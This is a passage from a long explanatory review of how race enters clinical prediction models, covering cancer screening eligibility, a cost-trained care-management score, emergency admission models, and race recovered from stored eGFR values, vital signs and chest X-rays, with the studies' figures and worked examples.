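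| Yes | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| No | 80 of 8,000 (1.0%) | 110 of 9,000 (1.2%) | 190 of 17,000 (1.1%) |

A recorded "no" is weaker evidence of low risk in group B, because some of those people do have a family history. A model without group as an input has to use the pooled figures, so it predicts about 131 cancers in group B and 149 in group A, when each has 140. A model that includes group can assign a recorded "no" a risk of 1.2% in group B and 1.0% in group A, which makes both predicted totals correct.

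Zink and colleagues compared two models of the risk of colorectal cancer within ten years. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One also included race and an interaction between race and family history. In that model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for White participants but by only 1.02 for Black participants. The model without race used a single factor of 1.26 for everyone. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants.

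Adding race raised the AUC among Black participants only from 0.608 to 0.611. But Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the people in the top half of predicted risk. As with the lung equations, adding race can move many people in a group across a shared threshold while hardly changing how the model ranks them relative to each other.

Unequal records probably explain only part of this shift. In the example, even if the records missed nearly every history, people in group B with a recorded history would still have more than twice the risk of the others. Missing histories alone therefore cannot reduce the factor from 1.80 to 1.02. False reports could reduce it that far, for instance if people mistook a relative's other cancer for colorectal cancer. Zink and colleagues accept that several kinds of misreporting may play a part, and their results held when they treated "don't know" answers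 differently.

Few participants reported a family history, so most of the change in the high-risk group must come from the race term. Among people with no known family history, this term gave Black participants 38% higher odds of cancer. If family history were as common and as predictive for them as for White participants, missing records could account for about 7% at most. Zink and colleagues attribute the rest to causes such as unequal screening, access to care and environment. Adding education, income and insurance to the model did not remove the difference in how well family history predicted cancer.

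Other inputs could have the same weakness. For example, a patient's own medical history is often incomplete if they have had little access to care. Zink doubts that family history is an isolated case, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity*.

### Eligibility for lung cancer screening

CT scans can find lung cancer early, but they also cause false alarms and unnecessary biopsies, so US guidelines recommend them only for people who have smoked heavily. Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, studied a model that estimates how many days of life a person would gain from three yearly scans. The model combines predictions of death from lung cancer and death from any cause. A higher risk of death from lung cancer increases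 the expected gain, while a higher risk of death from any cause reduces it, because someone saved from lung cancer would have less time left to live.

With all other inputs equal, African Americans had a 48% higher rate of death from lung cancer than White people and a 22% higher rate of death from any cause. Both rates were lower for Hispanic and Asian Americans than for White people.

When Landy and colleagues refitted both parts without race, the other coefficients barely changed, so very little of the race adjustment leaked into the remaining inputs, as in the kidney equation. In the lung cancer part, the factor for emphysema stayed at 1.74, and the factor for a family history of lung cancer rose from 1.42 to 1.43. The model with race had predicted 3% too many lung cancer deaths among African Americans, while the refitted model predicted 28% too few. Its accuracy for White people, who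 made up 86% of the development data for the lung cancer part, was almost unchanged.

A medical guideline recommends screening for people who would gain at least 16.2 days of life from it. Removing race from both parts of the model reduced the number of eligible African Americans by 39%, or about 414,000 people. It raised the number of eligible Hispanic Americans by 108% and of eligible Asian Americans by 73%. The original model estimated that the African Americans who lost eligibility would have gained an average of 18.5 days from screening, while the newly eligible people would gain fewer than 14.

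This comparison assumes that the model with race is right, as Landy and colleagues acknowledge. Their data support that assumption fairly well for African Americans, but they had only four lung cancer deaths to check it against for Asian Americans.

Even an accurate race term can be unfair in this model. African Americans' shorter life expectancy is partly a result of poorer access to care, and it lowers the gain the model calculates from screening them. Landy and colleagues therefore propose a counterfactual rule. For a patient who is not White, the model calculates the gain with the patient's own life expectancy and again with that of an otherwise identical White person, then uses the larger result. An African American smoker who would gain 15.5 days by the first calculation and 16.5 by the second therefore qualifies for screening.

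Nobody can lose eligibility under this rule. It made 13% more African Americans eligible and left the other groups unchanged. Also substituting a White person's risk of lung cancer made no additional African Americans eligible, because that risk is lower and so reduces the benefit of a scan. The online version of the model now applies the rule to life expectancy alone.

Coots and colleagues object to adjusting screening rules to equalise screening rates between groups. The threshold is meant to be the point where a scan's harms and benefits balance, so screening people below it does them more harm than good on average. In data from a screening trial, giving every group the White screening rate would mean lowering the threshold from a 2% risk of lung cancer to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raising it to about 2.6% for Black people. They cite Landy and colleagues' proposal as an example,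 but the counterfactual rule doesn't equalise rates or exclude anyone. The people it adds would gain an average of 15.5 days, just short of the threshold, so if the objection applies, the loss is small.

Coots and colleagues also argue against equalising false-negative rates, which differ between groups even when every prediction is accurate. At the 2% threshold, the model in their example missed 10% of lung cancers in Black people, 13% in White people and 44% in Hispanic people, mainly because the groups' risks are distributed differently. The false-negative rates in the colorectal study call for caution for the same reason.

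Blume and Aldrich reach the opposite conclusion about thresholds in *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*. They tested ten ways of choosing whom to screen on 52,667 people with a history of smoking, from the same southern cohort that Zink and colleagues used. Most methods found a smaller share of the lung cancers in Black participants than in White participants, and removing race did not solve this. Setting different thresholds by race nearly closed the gap, finding 71% to 73% of the cancers in Black participants and 72% to 74% of those in White participants, at similar false-positive rates.

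Which side is right depends on whether the predicted risks are accurate. A lower threshold for Black patients corrects an error if the model underestimates their risk, but otherwise leads to too many scans. The most recent evidence suggests that underestimation is common. The UN's cancer research agency (IARC) and its partners compared 16 existing models in 641,830 people, and IARC's *Performance of lung cancer risk prediction models in different racial and ethnic* (2026) summarises the results. Selecting people for screening with any of the models was more efficient than using the current US criteria and reduced racial differences in efficiency. But the models tended to underestimate risk in Black people, and most of the data used to develop them came from White people.

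### The same test in breast cancer

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger dataset of 931,186 women and about 3.3 million mammograms. Their model predicts advanced breast cancer to help doctors decide how often to screen a woman and whether to add other scans.

Among women screened every year, advanced cancer was about twice as common in Black women as in White women, but the model without race gave Black women an average risk only 16% higher. It predicted 39% fewer cancers than occurred among Black women and 28% more than occurred among Asian women. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the model with race had rated 75.3% as intermediate or high risk, compared with 47.5% for the model without race. The overall AUC was nearly the same with race (0.682) and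 without it (0.677), so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed these errors.

The model with race predicted exactly the right number of cancers in every group, but a logistic regression with a term for each group does this automatically in the data used to fit it, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The race term also has a drawback for Black women, because it raises the share rated intermediate or high risk from 24.1% to 58.5%. Even in the high-risk category, fewer than 1% of women develop advanced cancer within six years, so nearly all of those offered extra scans would not have developed it.

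### Arguments for leaving race out

A race term can improve calibration and still be objectionable. The American Medical Association regards race as a social and political construct and denies that it is itself a risk factor for illness. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) replies that a predictor only has to be associated with the outcome to be useful, whatever the reason. This is correct as a point about statistics, but the reason matters when doctors apply a model to new patients, because an association that depends on local conditions may not hold elsewhere.

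Coots and colleagues discuss a heart failure score that gave Black patients a lower risk because Black patients in its development data were less likely to die in hospital. The lower score could direct intensive care away from them. Black patients in the data may have died less often because those who reached these hospitals had unusually good access to care. In a hospital that serves poorer patients, the same race term might underestimate Black patients' risk.

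A prediction can also help preserve the disadvantage it reflects. An older calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success than White women. Critics feared that doctors would therefore discourage these women from trying. The developers have since produced a version without race that is about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy by group. Khor and colleagues favour including race, but call this a short-term measure that does nothing about the causes of unequal risk.

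Crude racial categories are a problem for every study described here. Khor and colleagues excluded multiracial patients because there were too few. Kerlikowske and colleagues could not separate Pacific Islander women, who have a raised risk of advanced breast cancer, from other groups. But removing the race term gives everyone an adjustment close to the majority's, which is no more tailored to the individual.

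The case for removing race is stronger if including it improves few decisions, because there is less benefit to weigh against the risk of stigma. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared models with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. As in their diabetes example, the benefit of including race was smaller than expected, partly because most people got the same decision either way, according to HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024). Coots and colleagues add that the benefit may be larger when care is rationed.

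That finding is an average over the whole population, and it may not hold for a minority. In the breast cancer study, at least a third of Black women moved into or out of the higher-risk categories when race was removed, and not all of them were borderline cases. Among Black women who did not develop advanced cancer, the median predicted risk fell from 0.44% to 0.27%, crossing the intermediate-risk cut-off of about 0.38%.

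Neighbourhood data cover some of the circumstances that race stands for, but they did not fully replace race in *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study*. The study compared a model that used race, one that used neighbourhood data, and one that used both. The model with both was the best calibrated in most comparisons. Because the researchers chose participants according to whether they had cancer, the results are enough to rank the models but not to check whether the predicted risks are right.

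### The federal evidence review

Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) analysed 58 studies in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review commissioned by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Of these studies, 24 examined the removal of race, and 19 of those concerned kidney function. The review defines removal as taking out the variable without changing the algorithm's other features, so its findings are more about dropping race than about refitting the model.

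Removing race from the kidney function equation narrowed some disparities and widened others, sometimes for the same patients. In one national database, the share of Black patients who qualified for a chronic kidney disease diagnosis more than doubled, which could give them earlier access to specialists and transplants. But among Black patients being treated for cancer, 5% became ineligible for cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, because their new kidney function estimates were below the safety limit. Another study projected that far fewer Black patients would qualify for cancer trials. Whether these changes protect patients or deprive them of treatment depends on which estimate is closer to their true kidney function.

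Outside kidney function, removing race sometimes did not reduce a model's accuracy. Two studies of an index that rates donated kidneys found that it predicted transplant failure equally well without the donor's race, and that the change might make 50 to 70 more kidneys from Black donors available each year. A model of postpartum depression became more accurate when its developers removed race, though rebalancing the data to better represent patients improved it more.

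Models that never included race can also be wrong in ways that harm Black patients. Hospitals planned to use severity scores to ration intensive care in a crisis, giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival. A study of 113,158 emergency patients examined SOFA, a score based on how well the organs are working. In the top priority category, 5.3% of Black patients died, compared with 6.9% of White patients. Black patients therefore had to be healthier to get the same priority. Making the death rates about equal required moving another 2,611 Black patients into the category, or 9.4% of the Black patients in the study.

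Tipton and colleagues could not identify a strategy that generally works best, because each strategy's effect depended on the algorithm, the disease, the patients and the outcome. Little of their evidence came from real care. Of the 44 studies that tested a remedy, 26 compared models or simulated their effects, and only one was a randomised trial.

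## Models trained on health-care costs and admission decisions

Researchers can check an eGFR against measured GFR, and a cancer model's predictions against later diagnoses. Many deployed models have no such reference. Developers train them on records of what an institution did, such as what an insurer paid for a patient's care or whether a doctor admitted the patient to hospital, and usually test them on the same kind of record. A model can therefore reproduce an institution's unequal treatment of two groups and still do well on the test. Lung function equations also lack a good reference, but the volume a patient exhales is at least a physical measurement.

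### A care-management score that predicted costs

The best-known case is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its use at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

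The score did not use race. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. This label seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more and one aim of the programme was to save money. Other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, built similar tools.

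At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably couldn't raise the share that far, because it would have to predict each patient's number of conditions, whereas the simulation used the actual number.

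The score looked fair on costs, by contrast, because it was well calibrated for cost in both groups and, if anything, slightly underestimated what Black patients would cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still underestimate Black patients' illness because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

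A little algebra shows why predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Suppose that a patient's cost is

C = a + bH − wA + e

where H is the number of chronic conditions, b is the cost of treating each one, and A is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. The shortfall in spending on Black patients is w, and e is noise that averages zero in each group at every score. If the score R is calibrated on cost in both groups, patients with score R cost R on average, whatever their race. Solving for H gives

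average H at score R = (R − a + wA) / b

so Black patients have w/b more conditions than White patients with the same score. With w = $1,800 and b = $3,000, the gap is 0.6 conditions. An auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find no error in either group, however large w is.

Leaving out race did not prevent this, probably because the previous year's costs already reflected lower spending on Black patients. If the inputs had carried no information about race, the score would have overestimated Black patients' costs and put more of them above the threshold. An auditor comparing predicted with actual costs would have reported an error, and correcting it would have made the selection of patients worse.

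### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three excluded race and differed only in their label: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active conditions |
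|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new label was worse for finding expensive patients, since the group accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Keeping the same inputs and training process but using a new label that combined costs with health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix left race out of the model but depended on recorded race, as did the correction of transplant waiting times.

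In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the label more cleanly by reanalyzing a public synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had generated from the original records. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions. Across all patients the prediction was almost right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed, but it fell short by 0.65 conditions more for Black patients than for White patients. They then fitted two models of the same type, one to costs and one to conditions. Training on conditions instead of costs reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost-trained model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed.

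The improved label is still flawed because, like a diabetes label based on past diagnoses, it partly reflects who gets to see a doctor. In the original data, Black patients were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94), so the true gap in illness could be wider than the recorded one.

Even an accurately recorded label can leave out part of what matters. Coots and colleagues give the example of the Framingham score, an early model of heart risk. It predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black patients but did not predict heart failure, which is more common among them, so it was a poor guide to their overall cardiovascular risk. Later models added heart failure and other outcomes.

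### Emergency admissions with and without race

A cost label can be replaced with a health label when the records contain some measure of health, but replacing a label is harder when it is a doctor's decision and nobody recorded whether the decision was right. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) studied such a label in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*. They trained neural networks to predict whether an emergency visit would end in admission, using 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019 from the public MIMIC-IV dataset. The inputs were those available at triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient: age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, how urgent the nurse judged the case to be, and how and when the patient arrived. One version of the model also used race.

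Adding race barely changed the overall AUC, which was 0.839 with race and 0.838 without it, and accuracy was 76.8% either way. It had a much larger effect on sensitivity, the share of the patients doctors admitted that the model had flagged for admission. The last four rows of the table are calculated from the study's error rates and patient counts.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
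| Visits that ended in admission | 43.5% | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Sensitivity, without race | 64.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| Sensitivity, with race | 65.4% | 43.2% | 38.9% |
| Share flagged, without race | 37.8% | 23.4% | 19.8% |
| Share flagged, with race | 38.6% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
| Flagged patients whom doctors admitted, without race | 74.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| Flagged patients whom doctors admitted, with race | 73.7% | 70.6% | 69.4% |

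For Black patients in the validation data, adding race removed about 735 correct flags and 774 false ones. Accuracy for this group therefore hardly changed, but the model now missed more than half of the admissions. As the last two rows show, adding race also made a flag about equally reliable as a sign of admission in every group. Without race, flags were less reliable for Black and Hispanic patients than for White patients.

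Adding race changed the average predicted probability much less than it changed sensitivity. It lowered the average prediction by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. If the version with race gets each group's average about right, the actual gap between White and Black patients was 15 points, and removing race reduced the predicted gap by only about a third, to about 10 points.

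### How a calibrated model can miss more patients

Licoppe and colleagues found that both versions were fairly well calibrated in every group, except that they overestimated risk among patients with the highest predictions. As in lung cancer screening, error rates can differ between groups even when the predictions are accurate. An invented example shows how adding race can create such a difference. Doctors admit 400 of the 1,000 patients in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. In both groups, 40% of admitted patients have severe symptoms, 30% moderate and 30% mild, while among patients sent home the shares are 5%, 10% and 85%.

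| Symptoms | Admitted, group A | Admitted, group B | Admitted, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 190 (84%) | 80 of 120 (67%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| Moderate | 120 of 180 (67%) | 60 of 140 (43%) | 180 of 320 (56%) |
| Mild | 120 of 630 (19%) | 60 of 740 (8%) | 180 of 1,370 (13%) |

A model without group as an input predicts the probabilities in the last column. If it flags everyone with a probability above 50%, it flags severe and moderate cases and finds 70% of the admissions in each group. A model with group as an input predicts the probabilities in the other two columns, which are exactly right for each group. But it gives moderate cases in group B a probability of 43%, so it doesn't flag them at the same threshold. Sensitivity in group B falls from 70% to 40%, while accuracy rises from 82% to 84%.

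Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove that the best possible prediction from race and the other inputs always satisfies sufficiency, meaning that people with the same score have the same chance of the recorded outcome in every group. The prediction does not generally satisfy separation, which requires equal error rates. When groups differ only in how common the outcome is, as in the example, leaving race out equalises the error rates and adding it makes them unequal. The Boston data don't fit this pattern exactly, since sensitivity was already unequal when race was left out.

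A hospital that wants to miss fewer patients could also lower the threshold for flagging a patient, which would cause more false alarms. In the example, a threshold of 40% would restore group B's sensitivity to 70% without changing any prediction.

### Two explanations for the same records

This analysis treats doctors' admission decisions as correct. Doctors admitted 60 of the 140 patients in group B with moderate symptoms. Those 60 may have been the only ones who needed a bed, in which case the model that uses group membership is correct. Or group B's moderate cases may have been just as ill as group A's, in which case about 93 needed a bed and doctors wrongly sent 33 home. That model's 43% should then be 67%, and the other model's 56% is closer. The hospital's records would show the same symptoms and admissions in either case. A third possibility is that doctors admit people in group A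 too readily.

No calculation on these records alone can distinguish between the explanations. Pfohl and colleagues argue more generally that when measurement is biased, a model that predicts well in the observed data may be systematically wrong about the people it is meant for, and that detecting this requires knowing how the bias arose. Biased measurement was less of a problem for the kidney equation because measured GFR doesn't depend on a doctor's opinion of how ill the patient is.

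Licoppe and colleagues warn that a model with race may underestimate Black and Hispanic patients' need for admission and lead to missed or delayed admissions. They advise against using race in such a model until its effect has been evaluated, and suggest that race may be more appropriate for auditing. The advice to audit is sound, but their data show only that the model with race was closer to what doctors did for these patients. Removing race does not guarantee a better answer either, because the remaining inputs include a nurse's judgement of urgency.

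*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared visits to the same hospital by Black and White patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. Doctors admitted 37.7% of the White patients and 35.0% of the Black patients. Matching removed most of the raw difference, partly because White patients were on average nine years older before matching. The remaining 2.7 points could reflect bias, or differences in illness that the four matching variables did not capture. Matching on triage scores would hide part of the inequality if the scores were biased, but repeating the analysis without them gave similar results.

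### Other evidence of need

An auditor who cannot trust the label needs evidence that does not come from the original decision, such as what happened to patients afterwards. If, among patients sent home with the same predicted risk, Black patients died or came back more often than White patients, this would suggest that doctors had sent home sicker Black patients. The comparison is less useful for admitted patients, because treatment may have prevented the outcome that would have shown they needed it. Unequal access to care and deaths from other causes can also distort the comparison, as they can in tests of the lung equations. Obermeyer and colleagues add that judging hospitals by readmission and death rates penalises those that serve poor or non-White patients.

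Some later outcomes are themselves staff decisions. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* analysed 297,355 emergency visits. After adjustment, the odds that staff initially sent a patient to the area for serious cases were 24% lower for Black patients and 13% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. The difference appeared for complaints such as chest pain, where staff rely on the patient's description, but not where they could use a number, a visible sign or a fixed protocol. As a check, the study examined patients whom staff later moved to that area. A later move suggests that the first decision was wrong, but staff who underestimated a patient's illness on arrival may continue to underestimate it.

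Independent physical measurements are the closest equivalent to measured GFR. Obermeyer's team compared the laboratory results and vital signs of patients with the same score, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. Differences in spending or diagnosis cannot easily explain these results. However, each measurement covers only one disease, and the team assessed kidney disease using creatinine, which can differ between groups with the same kidney function.

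Test results also exist only for patients whom somebody decided to test. In the matched comparison by Chang and colleagues, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. Developers often count untested patients as healthy. If tests came back positive equally often in both groups, the records would then show about 8% fewer infections among Black patients only because doctors tested them less often. Doctors ordered troponin, a test for heart damage, more often for Black patients (19.3% against 17.2%), which could bias the records in the opposite direction. A research study can avoid this bias by testing everyone, as the studies of measured GFR did, but that costs far more than reusing hospital records.

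The remaining option is to ask experts to review a sample of cases and judge who needed admission. Experts can consider details that no single test measures, but they may share the biases of the staff they are checking, and they depend on what those staff wrote down. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) shows that professional judgements of similar patients can diverge. In 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, nurses gave Black and Hispanic patients slightly less urgent scores than White patients for most of the five symptoms studied, but doctors then examined and treated the Black and Hispanic patients more intensively. For chest pain, the average amount of billable work was 22% higher for Black patients than White patients. The nurses may have underestimated how ill these patients were, or White patients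 may have needed fewer tests in the emergency department because they were more likely to have a regular doctor within the hospital network.

Doctors' review did little to correct the care-management score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up an expected 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised Black patients' share to 26.9%.

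Every check has weaknesses, so an auditor learns most from using several that are unlikely to fail in the same way. The evidence against the care-management score is convincing because diagnoses, blood tests and avoidable hospital costs all supported the same conclusion. Evidence on emergency admissions is much less consistent. Nurses rated Black patients as less urgent, doctors gave them more intensive care, and after matching, doctors in Boston admitted them slightly less often.

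When the evidence conflicts, an auditor can still calculate how much bias it would take to change a decision. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for unmeasured causes. In the invented example, the model that knew the group did not flag moderate cases in group B because doctors had admitted only 60 of the 140. If all 60 needed a bed and doctors wrongly sent home at least 11 of the other 80, then more than half of the moderate cases needed a bed and the model should have flagged them. An auditor could check this by having those 80 cases reviewed, which would be a manageable task.

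## Race recovered from clinical records and images

The cost and admission models in the previous section learned unequal treatment from their labels, but inputs can also be a problem. A developer who deletes the race column from hospital records may leave an almost exact copy of it in the eGFR column.

### The race factor in a stored eGFR

Take again the 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dl. Suppose his record contains his creatinine, age and sex, and an eGFR of 64.7 that a laboratory calculated years ago with the 2009 equation. Without its race term, the equation gives 55.9. Dividing the stored value by this one gives

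64.7 / 55.9 = 1.157

which is the race factor of 1.159, apart from rounding. If the laboratory had not recorded him as Black, the stored value would be 55.9 and the ratio 1. Rounding the estimates to whole numbers hides nothing here, since 65/56 is still 1.16. It could only blur the answer for an eGFR below about 6, when the kidneys have almost stopped working.

A learning algorithm can find this pattern without the formula. When creatinine is above κ, taking natural logarithms of the 2009 equation gives

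log(eGFR) = constant − 1.209 × log(Scr) − 0.0071 × age + (a term for sex) + 0.148 × A

where A is 1 for patients recorded as Black and 0 for everyone else. The record contains every quantity except A, so A is a weighted sum of the others, and a linear model with those inputs can reproduce any race term exactly. In the linear model from the first section, R² is then 1, the gap c(1 − R²) is zero, and the whole race adjustment leaks back.

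The ratio reflects the race the laboratory had on file, which may be wrong, and it only separates Black patients from everyone else. An analyst also has to know which equation the laboratory used, because the older MDRD equation had a factor of 1.18 or 1.21, depending on the version. Sometimes race can be recovered without calculating the ratio. Vanderbilt Health describes a laboratory system that reported the higher value as "eGFR AA". If a hospital fills such a field only for Black patients, a model can learn race from whether the field is blank.

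Old lung function results have the same weakness. If a patient blew 2.4 litres and this was recorded as 80% of the predicted value, the prediction was 3.0 litres. In the earlier example, the prediction was 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 for a White patient.

In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) describe four ways race correction survives in clinical AI. Developers may include race explicitly, build a separate model for each race, or use variables that already contain a correction, such as the stored eGFR. A model may also infer race from proxies. Abdalla and colleagues argue that the intuitive remedy fails in all four cases, often because earlier corrections still affect the data.

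Recalculating every old eGFR with the 2021 equation would stop the ratio from revealing race, but it wouldn't change diagnoses already recorded using the old estimates. At a creatinine of 1.4, the non-Black man's old estimate was below 60 and the Black man's was above it, so doctors may have diagnosed chronic kidney disease only in the non-Black man. If a model is trained to predict these diagnoses and other inputs reveal race, it can learn to give Black patients a lower risk at the same creatinine, which would reproduce the effect of the old race correction.

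### Race predicted from vital signs

Other measurements predict race less accurately. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict it from routine measurements of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen saturation during a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. They used data from 10,763 stays in US intensive care units in 2014 and 2015, 85% of them by White patients. The researchers matched patients from different groups on age, sex, diagnosis at admission and a severity score so that the models could not rely on differences in illness. This left 844 Black and 844 White patients for the main comparison.

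Of the three methods trained and then tested on held-out patients (logistic regression and two that combine many decision trees), the best distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.74. The same method reached 0.67 for Hispanic and White patients, and 0.74 for Hispanic and Black patients, though with only 222 people in each group.

An AUC of 0.74 means that vital signs predict race well above chance, but far less reliably than the stored eGFR, which reveals it with certainty. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in two groups of equal size, this AUC corresponds to an R² of about 0.17. Refitting the linear model without race would then recover about a sixth of a race adjustment from the vital signs.

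The strongest signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin. Earlier studies had found that skin colour affects its readings. The AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate as inputs, but 0.60 when oxygen measurements from a tube in an artery replaced the oximeter readings. The median oximeter reading was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while the medians from the artery were almost equal, at 97.6% and 97.4%. An error in a device can therefore make its readings a proxy for race, and a reading that is too high can also hide a dangerous lack of oxygen.

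Other suspected causes mattered less. Blood pressure from arm cuffs, which can be inaccurate in patients with obesity, predicted race about as well as blood pressure measured in an artery (AUC 0.64 against 0.63). The frequency of measurements, which could reflect differences in care, predicted race with an AUC of only 0.57. With arterial measurements of both oxygen and blood pressure, the AUC was still 0.64. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that the severity score may not describe illness equally well in each group, or that doctors may have chosen different kinds of patients for an arterial line.

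The models may also have relied partly on differences between hospitals. The researchers did not match patients by hospital, and hospitals with more Black patients may have used different monitors or recorded readings differently. Small differences between the AUCs also deserve little weight. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.61 with all the vital signs but 0.73 after the researchers removed blood pressure. Removing information cannot make race easier to predict, so the increase probably came from overfitting to a small sample.

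Developers can recalculate a stored eGFR without the race term, but they can hardly leave vital signs out of an intensive-care model. Velichkovska and colleagues therefore recommend using recorded race to check such models for bias.

### Race predicted from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that neural networks could predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists had generally assumed nobody could do. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. By the same conversion as for vital signs, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an R² of about 0.64.

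The researchers tested several explanations, and none accounted for much of this performance. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the recorded diseases with at most 0.61. A model with age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The researchers also clipped the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, because Black people have denser bones on average, and the AUC was still about 0.95. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks could also predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

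Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race from medical images and concluded that removing race from the images may be impossible. They did not test whether diagnostic models rely on race, so their experiments do not support their further claim that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. They acknowledge that their work established no new disparities in performance.

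*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes later research that explains some of the signal. One study predicted race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. Another found that technical settings, including the direction of the beam through the chest, contribute a great deal. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that imaging practice was responsible, because their networks worked across hospitals, but many hospitals can share a practice. If staff everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, and the share of such patients differs by race, the patient's position becomes a proxy for race in all of those hospitals.

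### Decodable, represented and used

Race is decodable from an image if a model can learn to predict it from the image. A diagnostic model represents race if race can be predicted from the model's intermediate calculations. The model uses race if changing only the race-related part of those calculations would change its diagnosis.

Suppose that a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, one that rises with fluid around the lungs and one that differs by race, and that its score for fluid is

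score = 2 × (first number) + 0 × (second number)

This model represents race perfectly but does not use it. A model can use race only if it represents race, which it can do only if race is decodable from the images. But a model may not represent race even when the images reveal it, and may not use race even when it represents it.

Researchers can test whether a model represents race by freezing it and training a small second model, called a probe, to predict race from its internal numbers. Sutariya and Petersen did this with a neural network they had trained on 34,400 chest X-rays to diagnose disease. The probe predicted race with an AUC of 0.64 on images from the same hospital and 0.62 on images from another, far below the roughly 0.97 that networks trained to predict race can reach. The studies differ in their images and methods, but a network trained for diagnosis seems to discard much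 of the racial information in an X-ray.

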